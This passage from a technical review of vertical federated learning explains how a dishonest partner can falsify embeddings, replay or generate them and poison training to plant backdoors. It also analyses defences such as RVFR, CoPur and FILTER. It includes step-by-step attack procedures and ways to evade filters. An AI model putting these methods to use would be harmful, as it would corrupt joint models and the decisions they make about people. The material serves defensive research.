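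Pang and colleagues also tried cruder inputs. Random inputs passed 11% of the time on average. Inputs made with the fast gradient sign method passed 3% of the time, because that method fools the model about one record without accounting for the rest. Dominating inputs passed 59% of the time on average in this comparison, where the attacker could see the other party's gradients.

The attack depends heavily on how the parties divide the features. With an even split of MNIST, fewer than 1% of unaltered inputs dominated the prediction. When one party held 19 of the 28 columns of each image, 72% of its unaltered inputs did. If an insurer finds that one partner decides every outcome, that partner may simply hold most of the information. Adding parties reduced the attacker's share of the features and its success. When the attacker had access to the gradients, the pass rate fell from 34.5% with two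 parties to 3.2% with five on MNIST, and from 99% to 49% on CIFAR-10. In tree-based models, each party holds some of the branching points, so an attacker cannot control the predictions for applicants whose path never reaches one of its own.

Pang and colleagues gauged the effect on fees by estimating each party's contribution from how sensitive the output was to that party's data. On Credit, the attacker's estimated share rose from 46% with honest inputs to 86% with dominating ones.

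### Replaying and generating embeddings

Qiu and colleagues study an easier task for the attacker, moving samples from one known class to another. In their replay attack, the wearable maker stores the embeddings of customers whom the model rates as low risk with high confidence. To get a high-risk applicant accepted, it sends one of these embeddings instead of the applicant's own. The attack requires access to the model's output probabilities.

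The generation attack, which needs the same access, searches for a stronger embedding than any in the stored data. The attacker starts with a row of zeros and combines it with the other party's real embeddings for high-risk customers. It raises one number by 0.01 and requests a prediction, then lowers it by 0.01 and requests another. The difference shows which direction favours "low", and the attacker moves the number that way. It repeats this 300 times, using 600 predictions, and saves the result to use for later applicants. An insurer that counted requests would have a good chance of noticing the attack.

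Qiu and colleagues ran experiments on eight datasets, mostly with two parties, and varied the attacker's share of the features from 10% to 90%. On three two-class tasks (company bankruptcies, advertising clicks and film reviews), the generation attack succeeded almost 99% of the time once the attacker held more than 30% of the features. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 it needed more than half of the features, and on photographs of facial expressions it reached 99% only with a 90% share. The researchers suggest that the attack needs a larger share on images because dividing a picture cuts the object in two, while dividing a table leaves each attribute whole.

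The CIFAR-10 results depend on a favourable choice of classes. The default test tried to make the model classify aeroplanes as cars, which worked for 57% of samples when the attacker held 30% of each image. Cars were the easiest of the nine possible targets for aeroplanes. Across all 90 pairs of classes, the average success rate was about 21%. The attack made the model classify horses as deer 87% of the time, but it almost never worked when the target was cars.

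The number of parties had a different effect in tests by Qiu and colleagues than in those by Pang and colleagues. Qiu and colleagues kept the attacker's share of the features at 10% and gave each new party another 10%, taken from the party with the labels. Success did not fall, and it even rose as the features became more evenly spread. In the tests by Pang and colleagues, each new party reduced the attacker's own share. Both results are consistent with an attacker doing well when no honest party has much more influence than it does, however many parties there are.

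### Adding poison when the attacker holds few features

Qiu and colleagues add a training-time step for an attacker with little influence. The attacker needs to know some training samples of the target class. In their experiments, it knew 1% of that class, or 50 images on CIFAR-10. Halfway through training, the attacker begins adding one fixed random vector to the embeddings of these samples. The labels stay correct, and the top model becomes more sensitive to the vector. After training, the attacker starts its search from this vector instead of from zeros.

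When the attacker held half of each CIFAR-10 image, this raised the success rate of the generation attack from nearly 60% to more than 90%, and that of the replay attack from 30% to 47%. On a two-class task, an attacker with only 10% of the features succeeded nearly 90% of the time.

The vector was much less effective on its own. For an attacker with a 30% share on CIFAR-10, adding it to an applicant's embedding had almost no effect, and even after the attacker had poisoned 9% of the target class, success was only slightly above 10%. On advertising clicks and film reviews, however, the vector alone worked well for an attacker with more than half the features.

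The weak CIFAR-10 result does not necessarily contradict the 99% that Bai and colleagues reported for *VILLAIN* in 2023, because their attacker poisoned 500 images, compared with 50 in the main test here, and used a carefully shaped trigger. The experiments by Qiu and colleagues show that a small, plain trigger can fail, but they are not evidence against triggers in general.

They also tested an attacker that cannot see the output probabilities but has labels for 1% of the samples in every class. The attacker trains a small substitute for the top model on its own embeddings and uses it to search for a strong embedding. This worked less well because the substitute contains no information about the other party. The attack was still effective when the attacker held more than half of the features, or more than 30% on two-class tasks.

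### Substituting a typical embedding

Liu and colleagues' triggerless attack, published in February 2026, needs no poisoning or test queries. The attacker knows one labelled sample of each class and stores the embeddings from its last pass through the training data. It groups these embeddings into clusters, uses the labelled samples to match each cluster to a class, and calculates the centre of the target class. When the chosen applicant appears, the attacker multiplies this centre by an amplification factor, adds a little noise to avoid sending the same vector each time, and submits the result.

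Amplification helps because the honest parties can outweigh a typical embedding. In the earlier example with a fixed top model, the clinic and the insurer together contributed (0.8, 0.9, 1.0) for a high-risk applicant. Suppose the wearable maker's low-risk customers have an average embedding of (1.0, 0.2, 0.1). If it sends this vector unchanged, the total is (1.8, 1.1, 1.1) and the probability of "low" is 50%. If it triples the vector, the total is (3.8, 1.5, 1.3) and the probability is 85%. Liu and colleagues recommend a factor slightly above the ratio of honest passive parties to attackers. Success usually dropped when the factor was more than twice that ratio.

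The experiments tested the attack with four passive parties on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, and with three on Criteo. The active party held only labels. On the four image datasets, between 85% and 94% of the manipulated samples received the target label. The attacker guessed labels poorly, getting only 21% right on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would get 10%. The attack still worked, probably because a cluster's centre is an average, which can point towards the right class even when many of the cluster's members have the wrong label.

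Liu and colleagues write that the attack maintains high performance with 32 passive parties, but on CINIC-10 its success rate fell from 100% with one passive party to 78% with eight and 54% with 32. On MNIST it was still 71% with 28 parties.

### The claim of a 2- to 50-fold advantage

According to the paper's abstract, the triggerless attack outperforms three trigger-based attacks "by 2 to 50 times". The three are *VILLAIN*, the BadVFL attack by Naseri and colleagues, and BackSplitVFL, which appears in the paper as BASL. The main comparison, with three or four passive parties, gives these success rates on manipulated samples:

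| Dataset | Triggerless | *VILLAIN* | BadVFL | BackSplitVFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.0% | 1.9% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.1% | 11.6% | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.1% | 7.9% | 9.2% | 9.1% |
| CINIC-10 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| Criteo | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Liu and colleagues say the advantage is in "overall performance" but do not define a measure that combines the datasets. The figure of 50 seems to come from MNIST, where 94.0% is about 50 times the 1.9% for *VILLAIN*. None of the 15 ratios in the table is close to 2. The ratios for Criteo are all about 1. For CINIC-10, one ratio is above 70 and another would require dividing by zero.

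The tie on Criteo is also uninformative. In the runs with triggers, the models correctly classified more than 99% of the target-class samples in training but only 77.5% of samples overall, so they may have been giving most samples the target label anyway.

The low scores for the older attacks are harder to accept. Bai and colleagues measured a success rate of 99% for *VILLAIN* on CIFAR-10 with four parties, but Liu and colleagues measured 8% with four passive parties. Label inference probably explains part of the gap. In the original experiments, at least 90% of the samples the attacker chose belonged to the target class. In the new comparison, all four attacks inferred labels with almost the same accuracy, about 21% on CIFAR-10, which suggests that they used the same simple method. When an attacker puts its trigger mainly on samples from other classes, the model learns little association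 between the trigger and the target class.

Poor label inference cannot be the only cause, though. When Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with two parties, *VILLAIN* succeeded on 99% of CIFAR-10 samples even though its label inference was just as bad. The active party has no features in their design, so the attacker in a two-party system appears to supply the whole input, with no embedding from an honest party to dilute the trigger. In that setting, *VILLAIN* and BadVFL both had success rates between 95% and 100% on all five datasets, while the triggerless attack reached 100%.

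The large advantage therefore appears only where label inference is poor and honest parties supply most of the input. The triggerless attack suits those conditions because it replaces the whole embedding and enlarges the replacement to match the number of honest parties. *VILLAIN* only adds a shift to an embedding that still carries evidence of the true class. The comparison shows that substitution can work where these versions of the older attacks fail, but not that triggers are generally weaker.

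### An attacker without queries or training labels

*Generic Adversarial Attack Framework Against Vertical Federated Learning* (IJCAI 2025) drops several earlier assumptions. It criticises Pang and colleagues for relying on other parties' records and on queries, which are resource-intensive and likely to alert the service provider. In its method, PGAC, the attacker has only labelled images from a different source. For example, the joint model might classify webcam pictures while the attacker has product photographs from Amazon. The attacker's images must include the target class, but they can also include many classes that the joint model does not use.

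The attacker first trains a proxy, which is its own imitation of the top model:

- It learns features that look alike in both kinds of image, so that labels from the product photographs carry over to the webcam pictures.
- It gives less weight to classes that seem to be missing from the joint task.
- It adjusts the proxy until the gradients it produces resemble the ones the active party returned during training.

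The attacker takes its labelled images, emphasises the regions that matter most for classification, and uses the results as a substitute for the other party's data. It then looks for an input that dominates the proxy model despite these images, hoping that the same input will dominate the real model.

When two parties each held half of every image, PGAC succeeded on 96% of samples from Office-31, 94% from ImageNet-Caltech and 89% from DomainNet. The joint tasks had 10, 84 and 40 classes, respectively. An attacker with real labelled training data and real test inputs did only three to four percentage points better. Under the same restrictions as PGAC, the attacks by Pang and colleagues and by Qiu and colleagues succeeded 62% to 68% of the time. Both were modified to use images from the wrong source instead of real data, and Pang and colleagues' attack could not make queries, so these figures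 mainly show how much the original attacks gain from that information.

PGAC worked surprisingly well with many parties. The active party kept half of each image, and 32 honest passive parties and the attacker divided the rest. The attacker held about 1.5% of the features but still succeeded on 85% of Office-31 samples, whereas Qiu and colleagues found that a 10% share was often too little without poisoning. The two studies used different images, bottom models and limits on the attacker's changes, so it is unclear which difference explains the gap. A party's share of the features is evidently only a rough guide to its influence.

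### What poisoning still adds

An attacker that supplies important features and expects to stay in the partnership has little need to poison training. It may even want training to go well, because the triggerless attack depends on a bottom model that separates the classes, which the insurer also wants. When Liu and colleagues cut the attacker's learning rate to a hundredth of everyone else's, the attack's success rate on MNIST fell from 94% to 3%.

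Poisoning is more useful to a party whose features have little influence on predictions. In the experiments by Qiu and colleagues, poisoning alone usually did not determine the prediction, but it gave the attacker more influence over the top model to exploit later. An attacker can get a similar benefit without planting any pattern. When Liu and colleagues raised the attacker's learning rate from 0.01 to 1 and kept the other parties' at 0.01, attack success rose from 71% to 98% on MNIST and from 51% to 98% on CIFAR-10. In another test, the attacker added a single layer to its own bottom model, and success on CIFAR-10 rose from 85% to more than 99%. The attacker falsified no records or embeddings during training, but Liu and colleagues class both changes as malicious.

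A trigger in the raw features also leaves the attacker less to do at prediction time, because the applicant can supply it. In a substitution attack, the wearable maker has to recognise the right applicant and falsify a message every time. It also has to work out which embedding will succeed from output probabilities, stored embeddings or a proxy, whereas a successful trigger is a pattern the attacker chose in advance.

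Only the poisoned version of the attack by Qiu and colleagues, among the attacks in this section, is a backdoor in the narrow sense. Calling the others backdoors could lead an insurer to choose the wrong remedy. Retraining on clean data can remove a planted association, but if an attack only replaced embeddings at prediction time, the model could be just as easy to manipulate after the whole system is retrained, even with every party behaving honestly during retraining.

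## Defences with proofs of recovery

The insurer can check whether an embedding fits what the other parties sent for the same customer, even though it cannot check whether the heart rates behind the embedding are real. People with serious illnesses tend to have both unusual medical records and unusual activity data, so the clinic's embedding gives some idea of what the wearable maker's should look like. An insurer that knew this pattern might spot a false embedding and even work out the true one.

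Two overlapping groups of researchers turned this idea into theorems. In 2021, Liu and colleagues presented RVFR, a defence for both training and prediction, at a workshop. A year later, in *CoPur*, Liu, Xie and colleagues assumed that training was honest and studied attacks on prediction in more detail.

### How the honest parties outvote a false embedding

Suppose the wearable maker, the clinic and the insurer each contribute one number per customer, and for honest parties the three numbers are always equal. One customer's numbers should be (2, 2, 2), but the wearable maker sends 9. The insurer looks for the value $t$ that makes (t, t, t) closest to (9, 2, 2), using the total

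$$|9-t|+|2-t|+|2-t|.$$

This total is smallest at $t=2$. Raising $t$ by one unit reduces the distance to the wearable maker's number by 1 but increases the combined distance to the two honest numbers by 2. The answer would still be 2 if the wearable maker sent 9,000.

The result depends on how the insurer measures distance. If it squared the three differences before adding them, the best $t$ would be their average, 4.33, and a larger lie would pull it further away. Liu and colleagues note in the CoPur paper that an older defence has the same weakness. It projects the received embeddings onto the nearest point that fits the pattern, and its error generally grows in proportion to the corruption.

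With only two parties, the method has no unique answer. If one sends 9 and the other 2, the total is 7 for every $t$ from 2 to 9.

### RVFR's four stages

Real embeddings contain many numbers, and the insurer must learn the pattern from training data that may already contain poison. RVFR therefore begins with what Liu and colleagues call quarantined training, in which the insurer trains with each partner separately, using a temporary top model that takes only that partner's embeddings. A dishonest wearable maker can still corrupt its own bottom model, but it can't distort the gradients that the clinic receives. The insurer then records the final embeddings of every training customer.

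In the second stage, the insurer disconnects from its partners and learns the pattern. It joins each customer's embeddings end to end into one column and puts the columns side by side in a table $H$. It then splits $H$ into honest embeddings $L$ and corruption $E$ with the help of an autoencoder, a network that squeezes a vector through a narrow middle layer and rebuilds it. If $A(L)$ is the rebuilt table, the insurer solves

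$$\min\;\sum_k \lVert C_k\rVert_2+\lambda\sum_j\lVert E_j\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad H=L+E,\;\;L=A(L).$$

Here $C_k$ is the output of the $k$-th unit of the narrow layer across all customers, and $E_j$ is the corruption in customer $j$'s column. The first sum favours patterns that need few units, and the second favours solutions in which most customers have no corruption. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

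The third stage purifies each customer's embeddings. Let $h$ be the joined embeddings the insurer received, $M$ the number of parties, and $[\cdot]_i$ the part that belongs to party $i$. The insurer searches for the $l$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl\lVert[h-A(l)]_i\bigr\rVert_2.$$

This is the total from the three-number example, with the length of a vector in place of the absolute value. In the fourth stage, the insurer trains its permanent top model on the purified embeddings and the true labels. When a new applicant arrives, the insurer purifies the embeddings the same way before making a prediction.

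### How many samples the attacker may poison

The guarantee for the second stage comes from Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2010), in *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit*, who studied how to find the pattern in a table when some columns are arbitrarily wrong. Suppose the honest columns lie in a linear subspace with $r$ dimensions, so that $r$ numbers are enough to describe any of them. If $\beta$ is the share of corrupted columns, their method finds that subspace exactly whenever

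$$\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\le\frac{9}{121\,\mu r}.$$

$\mu$ measures how unevenly the customers support the pattern. Its best value is 1, and it grows when a dimension depends on only a few customers. If ten customers with a rare heart condition were the only evidence for a dimension, an attacker could hide that dimension by poisoning their data.

With $\mu=1$ and $r=5$, the right-hand side is 9/605, or about 0.0149, which allows the attacker to poison about 1.5% of the samples, roughly 880 out of 60,000. With $r=20$, the limit falls to 0.37%.

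These limits are cautious. Xu and colleagues also show that no method can always succeed once the corrupted share reaches $1/(r+1)$, which is one-sixth for $r=5$. If the columns form six groups of equal size, each along its own direction, any five groups could be the honest ones. For $r=5$, recovery may be possible when the corrupted share is between 1.5% and 17%, but this theorem does not guarantee it. When the honest columns also contain small random errors, as real embeddings do, the constant 9/121 shrinks to 9/1024. This lowers the limit for $r=5$ to 0.18%, and the recovery is only approximate.

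RVFR uses an autoencoder because real embeddings usually follow a curved pattern. The RVFR paper proves that the autoencoder finds the same subspace as the older method, but only if the network is linear, its middle layer has exactly $r$ units, and training reaches the best possible solution. The experiments used non-linear networks and replaced the strict requirement $L=A(L)$ with a penalty, so the theorem gives reason to expect the method to work but does not guarantee it for the system tested.

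### How many parties may be dishonest

The guarantee for the third stage assumes that the autoencoder has learned the pattern and reproduces every honest vector exactly. It also requires more than half of the parties to be honest. The remaining condition concerns the differences between vectors that fit the pattern. Let $v$ be any such difference, $S$ any group of parties as large as the honest majority, and $\bar S$ the rest. Then

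$$\sum_{i\in S}\lVert v_i\rVert_2>\sum_{i\in\bar S}\lVert v_i\rVert_2$$

must hold for every $v$ other than zero. In other words, whenever two customers differ, every such majority must account for more than half of the difference. If so, purification returns the true embeddings, however large the corruption.

To prove this, suppose the true vector is $l^*$, the corruption is $e$, and another candidate is $l^*-v$. The honest parties sent their true embeddings, so this candidate adds $\lVert v_i\rVert$ to the total for each of them. For each dishonest party, it can reduce the total by at most $\lVert v_i\rVert$, from $\lVert e_i\rVert$ to $\lVert e_i\rVert-\lVert v_i\rVert$. By the condition, the increases exceed the reductions, so the true vector always has the smallest total. The size of $e$ cancels out, so an attacker gains nothing by amplifying its embedding.

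An honest majority alone is not enough for recovery. Suppose the wearable maker's number is always three times each of the other two, so correct numbers have the form (3t, t, t). A customer's numbers should be (6, 2, 2), but the wearable maker sends 15 instead of 6. At $t=2$, the total difference from the received numbers is 9, all of it from the wearable maker. At $t=5$, the total is only 6, because the false number fits and the two honest ones are off by 3 each. The insurer would choose $t=5$ and wrongly change both honest parties' numbers from 2 to 5.

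Counting the parties that don't fit, instead of adding their distances, would give the right answer in this example, because only one party is wrong at $t=2$ and two are wrong at $t=5$. Liu and colleagues start from this count but replace it with distances because the counting problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it quickly in general. An insurer with two partners could try each combination. It could also rescale the embeddings so that no party gains weight by sending larger numbers.

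### What RVFR achieved on NUS-WIDE

Liu and colleagues tested RVFR on NUS-WIDE against the 2020 gradient-replacement attack, with "buildings" as the target label. The attacker held all the text features in the two-party test and half of them in the four-party test. In the table, backdoor accuracy means the attack success rate.

| Parties | Measure | No defence | Laplacian noise | Sparsification | RVFR |
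|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Main-task accuracy | 86.6% | 82.4% | 84.4% | 86.2% |
| Two | Backdoor accuracy | 99.3% | 35.3% | 23.5% | 9.5% |
| Four | Main-task accuracy | 86.4% | 85.3% | 86.2% | 83.5% |
| Four | Backdoor accuracy | 49.3% | 31.7% | 12.7% | 3.6% |

RVFR blocked the backdoor best with both two and four parties. It barely lowered ordinary accuracy with two parties, but with four it lowered it by 2.9 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for sparsification.

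The theorem does not cover the most impressive result, the fall from 99.3% to 9.5%, because one attacker among two parties leaves no honest majority. In the simple example, every value between the true and the false number fitted equally well, so the insurer's result in such a case depends on details such as the size of each party's embeddings and where the search starts. The four-party test has an honest majority of three, but Liu and colleagues did not check whether it met the condition on differences.

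The limit on poisoned samples is easier to assess. If the RVFR team poisoned 0.25% of training samples, as the 2020 study did, and $\mu$ was 1, the condition holds for a linear pattern of up to 29 dimensions. The joined embeddings had 64 numbers in the two-party test, so the pattern could have been that small, but the paper gives neither $r$ nor $\mu$.

The results also don't measure recovery, which is the subject of the theorems. Backdoor accuracy shows how many triggered images the model still classified as buildings, not how many of the others it classified correctly. A defence that made the model classify every triggered animal image as "water" would score 0%, even though every prediction would be wrong. Zhao and colleagues measured the recovery of correct predictions separately in their 2026 benchmark, but RVFR and CoPur are not among the eight defences they tested.

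### Targeted and non-targeted attackers

The limit on poisoned samples is more realistic for a targeted backdoor than for a non-targeted attack. An attacker with a target label has a reason to leave most samples alone, and RVFR's threat model assumes that it will. A non-targeted attacker has no such reason, and if the wearable maker adds noise to every training embedding, every column of $H$ is corrupt. The ratio $\beta/(1-\beta)$ grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches 1, so the condition fails for any $r$ and $\mu$. The third stage's guarantee then fails too, because it depends on an autoencoder that has learned the honest pattern.

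Purification may still help against some attackers who corrupt every sample. In Tasneem's swapping attack, suppose the wearable maker sends $-t$ during training whenever the honest number is $t$. The autoencoder learns the pattern $(-t, t, t)$, and the top model trains on it. For a new applicant with $t=2$, the wearable maker sends the true number, so the insurer receives $(2, 2, 2)$. The closest vector that fits the learned pattern is $(-2, 2, 2)$, which the top model handles correctly. This would not work if the wearable maker had sent noise during training, because noise leaves no consistent pattern to restore.

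Even targeted attackers can exceed RVFR's limit. In *VFLIP*, Cho, Han and colleagues (2024) point out that an attacker can easily choose how much to poison, and they test budgets from 10% to 90%. These are presumably percentages of the target class, since the attacks they study poison only samples of that class. On CIFAR-10, where each class makes up a tenth of the data, the budgets would then be 1% to 9% of the training set. For $r=5$ and $\mu=1$, only the lower end of that range is within the limit.

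### CoPur at prediction time

Liu and colleagues designed CoPur for devices such as a phone and a watch, where one owner controls both the sensors and the top model and can protect the training. They acknowledge that a malicious partner in vertical federated learning would probably attack during training as well. CoPur is therefore relevant to the insurer if the wearable maker trains honestly and substitutes false embeddings only after the model is finished, but not if it has planted a trigger during training.

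The insurer trains an autoencoder on honest embeddings, and then trains the top model on the autoencoder's output. When an applicant arrives, some parties may send false embeddings and others may send nothing. If $\Omega$ is the set of parties whose embeddings arrived, the insurer solves

$$\min_l\;\sum_{i\in\Omega}\lVert[h-l]_i\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert[A(l)-l]_i\rVert_2\le\delta.$$

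The first sum compares $l$ only with the data that arrived. The constraint covers all the parties, so the pattern fills in any missing data. The allowance $\delta$ is needed because a real autoencoder never reproduces its input perfectly. The top model then makes its prediction from $A(l)$.

A missing embedding is easier to repair than a false one. Suppose the wearable maker's number is always the sum of the clinic's and the insurer's, as in (5, 3, 2). If the 5 is missing, the insurer can add 3 and 2. If the wearable maker sends 9 instead, the insurer can tell that a number is false but not who sent it, because the clinic could have caused the same mismatch by sending 3 instead of 7.

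CoPur's theorems set different conditions for recovering missing embeddings and correcting false ones. With a perfect autoencoder, the insurer can recover missing embeddings exactly if no two different vectors that fit the pattern agree on all the embeddings that arrived. It can correct $q$ false embeddings if $q$ is less than half the number that arrived and, as in RVFR, the remaining parties account for more than half of every difference between two such vectors. In the best case, where all the parties' true embeddings are identical, the insurer can correct the errors even if nearly half of the embeddings that arrive are false.

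With an imperfect autoencoder, the purified embeddings are within a distance $\Delta$ of what honest ones would have produced. This requires that, in every difference longer than $\Delta$, the honest parties' part exceeds the others' part by more than $2\delta$. To guarantee the predicted label too, the insurer needs a top model whose prediction doesn't change within that distance. Liu and colleagues suggest randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, but they left it out of their reported results because it made little difference to accuracy. Even with smoothing, the applicant is only guaranteed the label that honest embeddings would give, which can still be wrong.

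The number of false embeddings a given system can tolerate is also hard to calculate. The *Supplemental Material for CoPur* states that its analysis can determine this number only in extreme cases, such as identical embeddings from every party. An insurer that adopted CoPur would know that a limit exists but not whether one dishonest partner would exceed it.

### CoPur's results

The tests used NUS-WIDE with four parties and ExtraSensory with ten. ExtraSensory contains phone and watch readings, and the task was to predict whether one particular person was sitting, using 465 test samples. The percentages below are shares of correct predictions under attack, so they measure recovery directly, unlike RVFR's backdoor figures. In the "flipped" attack, a party reverses the signs of its true embedding and multiplies it by 10, which requires no knowledge of the model, the labels or the other parties'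 data.

| Dataset and attack | No defence | Projection | CoPur |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUS-WIDE, one party aims for "grass" | 4.5% | 81.3% | 83.7% |
| The same, with another party missing | 4.2% | 70.7% | 71.8% |
| NUS-WIDE, one party flipped | 68.4% | 64.3% | 82.1% |
| The same, with another party missing | 61.7% | 52.1% | 74.1% |
| ExtraSensory, one party aims for the wrong label | 40.4% | 53.6% | 79.0% |
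| ExtraSensory, one party flipped | 69.6% | 75.0% | 82.6% |
| ExtraSensory, two parties missing | 78.9% | 81.5% | 82.2% |

CoPur recovered most of the lost accuracy. Without an attack, its accuracy on ExtraSensory was 85.7%, slightly higher than the undefended system's. Its lead over projection is less consistent. Against the targeted attack on NUS-WIDE with another party missing, the two differ by about one point, which is less than the variation between runs. On that dataset, CoPur leads by a large margin only against flipped embeddings, an attack the team designed with projection's weakness in mind.

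The targeted attacker was strong in that it could see the top model and the other parties' embeddings, and could submit embeddings as large as it liked. But it searched for embeddings that would fool the top model without accounting for the purification step. An attacker that adapted to CoPur might do better where the theorem's condition fails.

Tests on ExtraSensory with several attackers show that the condition matters. CoPur's accuracy stayed high when three of the ten parties flipped their embeddings, but fell noticeably when a fourth did too, although the other six were still honest.

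Missing embeddings alone did little harm on ExtraSensory, and several other defences did about as well as CoPur. Missing data can do much more harm on other datasets. Valdeira and colleagues found that on HAPT, another set of phone sensor readings, the accuracy of a standard system fell from 91.6% to 67.3% when 10% of the parties' feature blocks were missing at prediction time. The accuracy of their own method, which trains the model to work with any available combination of parties, fell only from 94.2% to 93.9%. An insurer worried only about missing data can therefore train the model to work without it and does not need to reconstruct it.

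### When the honest parties cannot fill the gap

Chen, Xiang and colleagues argue in *Universal Backdoor Defense via Label Consistency in Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) that purification works poorly in this setting because the active party cannot see its partners' data or bottom models. This is a good argument against methods that remove suspicious neurons from the whole model, but RVFR and CoPur need only the embeddings that the active party already receives.

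These defences can restore only what the honest parties' embeddings already imply. This is their main weakness, because the more new information a partner contributes, the less the others can check it. Suppose two applicants have the same clinic records and application forms, and only their heart rates show that one is medium risk and the other high. The difference between them then comes entirely from the wearable maker, and the condition for recovery fails. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this case in the CoPur paper. It is a problem for the insurer, which brought in the wearable maker because nobody else had the heart rates.

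If the parties' data do not overlap enough, the insurer can still try to detect cheating. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) describes an audit that compares a partner's results with those from a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor. The audit has a 99.99% chance of detecting a partner that tampers with more than 5.4% of predictions. Randomly checking 166 predictions would be enough for that. But if the wearable maker tampered with the prediction for only one applicant in a thousand, 166 checks would have only about a 15% chance of detecting it.

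## Defences tested by experiment

The insurer sees every embedding its partners send, computes every gradient they get back and owns the top model. It can store old embeddings, return altered gradients and retrain the top model without asking anyone. It can't inspect its partners' records or bottom models, or easily drop a dishonest partner. Most of the defences below work within these limits. Unlike RVFR and CoPur, they are supported mainly by experiments, most of which involve attackers with a target label.

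### Disguising the labels

An active party can hide its labels by training on false ones. Liu and colleagues proposed this in their 2021 paper on averaged gradients, using what they call a confusional autoencoder. An encoder turns each true label $y$ into a soft label $\tilde y$, which divides the probability among several classes, and a decoder turns the soft label back into a true one, $\hat y$. The active party trains both on random labels before joint training starts, so it needs no customer data. It minimises

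$$\mathrm{CE}(y,\hat y)-\lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}(y,\tilde y)-\lambda_2\,\mathrm{Ent}(\tilde y).$$

CE is the cross-entropy between two labels, and Ent is the entropy, which grows as the probabilities become more equal. The first term keeps the true label recoverable, the second makes the soft label differ from the true label, and the third spreads the soft label over more classes. The insurer then computes all its gradients from soft labels. For a new applicant, the top model predicts a soft label and the decoder converts it back to an ordinary label.

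Suppose the soft label for "high" is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the model predicts (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). With a fixed softmax top model, the gradient is the prediction minus the soft label, (−0.4, 0.2, 0.2). If the wearable maker infers the label from the negative entry, which is in the position for "low", it will mistake this high-risk customer for a low-risk one.

The third term matters most against backdoors. An encoder that only swapped "high" and "low" would not stop gradient replacement, because the swap would apply to both the attacker's known customer and the triggered customers. Liu and colleagues found that the backdoor still succeeded with $\lambda_2=0$ and weakened as $\lambda_2$ rose. In their charts, the autoencoder blocked gradient replacement about as well as noise did, with less damage to main-task accuracy. It also remained effective on CIFAR-100 when three passive parties attacked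 together.

On CIFAR-10, the defence by Liu and colleagues reduced the accuracy of inferring labels from minus signs in the gradients from 100% to 0.1% or less. For gradient inversion with batches of 2,048, accuracy fell from 89% to between 25% and 30%. Main-task accuracy fell by at most 2.6 percentage points. But an attacker that used 40 labelled samples to train a classifier on its own bottom model still got at least 64% of the labels right, compared with 70% without the defence. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the method for attackers who already have labels. When they also rounded the gradients to a few fixed values, this attacker's accuracy fell to 32%, and main-task accuracy was 79% instead of 81%.

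A clean-label attacker can get past the autoencoder without knowing how it disguises labels. If the wearable maker knows which customers are low risk and adds its trigger to their data, the insurer trains on the same soft label for all of them. The top model learns to associate the trigger with that soft label, which the decoder turns back into "low". *FILTER* (Hu, Chen and Wang, 2026) tested the autoencoder against attackers who had labels. On CIFAR-10, the autoencoder reduced the success rate of the *VILLAIN* attack only from 91% to 81%, and lowered main-task accuracy from 72% to 64%.

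### Filtering late in training

Hu and colleagues designed their own defence, also called FILTER, for attackers who know labels. Such an attacker can start poisoning at any time and choose different customers in each pass through the data, so the insurer can't rely on a customer's past losses. FILTER compares customers within the current batch. In the experiments it started at pass 85 of 100, by which time the backdoor was usually in place:

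- The insurer takes one partner and one label at a time and looks for embeddings that are almost identical. Real customers differ, so a tight group suggests that the partner is sending the same trigger vector repeatedly. The insurer gives the largest such group random labels.
- It starts a second top model from scratch. The old model has learned the trigger so well that poisoned customers have unusually low losses. The new model therefore begins with only the 15% of each batch that has the highest losses.
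- In later passes, the insurer gives each customer the score $\ell_{\text{old}}/|\ell_{\text{old}}-\ell_{\text{new}}|$, where the two losses come from the old and new top models. The new model trains on the customers with the highest scores, and their share of the batch gradually rises to 90%.
- In the last few passes, the insurer also trains the new model on the lowest-scoring 10%, with shuffled labels, so that the trigger no longer points to any one class. The new model then replaces the old one.

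A poisoned customer might have a loss of 0.02 in the old model and 1.5 in the new one, which gives a score of about 0.01. An ordinary customer with losses of 0.3 and 0.5 scores 1.5.

Each filter stops a different attack. BackSplitVFL replaces the whole embedding with a trigger. Its success rate on CIFAR-10 was 85% without the first step and 0.2% with the full defence. VILLAIN adds a trigger to a real embedding, so its vectors are not nearly identical. Its success rate was 55% without the shuffled labels and 11% with the full defence. FILTER was weakest against the BadVFL attack by Naseri and colleagues, which still succeeded on 27% of triggered MNIST samples, down from 46%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the filter works less well when the model has not learned the backdoor well enough for poisoned samples to have low losses.

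The results look best on Bank Marketing, where the success rate of all four attacks fell to 0% and main-task accuracy was about 88%. This may be weak evidence of an effective defence, because nearly nine in ten customers in that dataset belong to the same class, and a model that always predicted this class would do about as well on both measures.

FILTER needs no clean reference data. It also worked against attackers who started poisoning at pass 90 or stopped at pass 97. The first filter counted vectors as "almost identical" only within a distance of 0.001, so an attacker could try to avoid it by adding noise to its trigger vectors. Hu and colleagues argue that too much noise weakens the backdoor, and in their tests noise made BackSplitVFL fail on every dataset except CIFAR-10. However, FILTER has no poison to remove if the wearable maker behaves honestly until training ends.

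### Cleaning the finished model

The universal backdoor defence (UBD) by Chen and colleagues starts after training. The insurer must have kept the training embeddings, and it needs clean validation data with labels. In the experiments this was 5% of the training set. The insurer goes through the classes one at a time:

- It collects the training customers who have the class as their label and whom the model also puts in that class. For the target class, this group should include most of the poisoned customers.
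- It divides their embeddings into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspect.
- It subtracts the average embedding of the clean validation customers in that class from the average of the suspect cluster. The difference is a candidate trigger.
- It adds the candidate to the embeddings of validation customers from the other classes and measures how many the model moves into the class.

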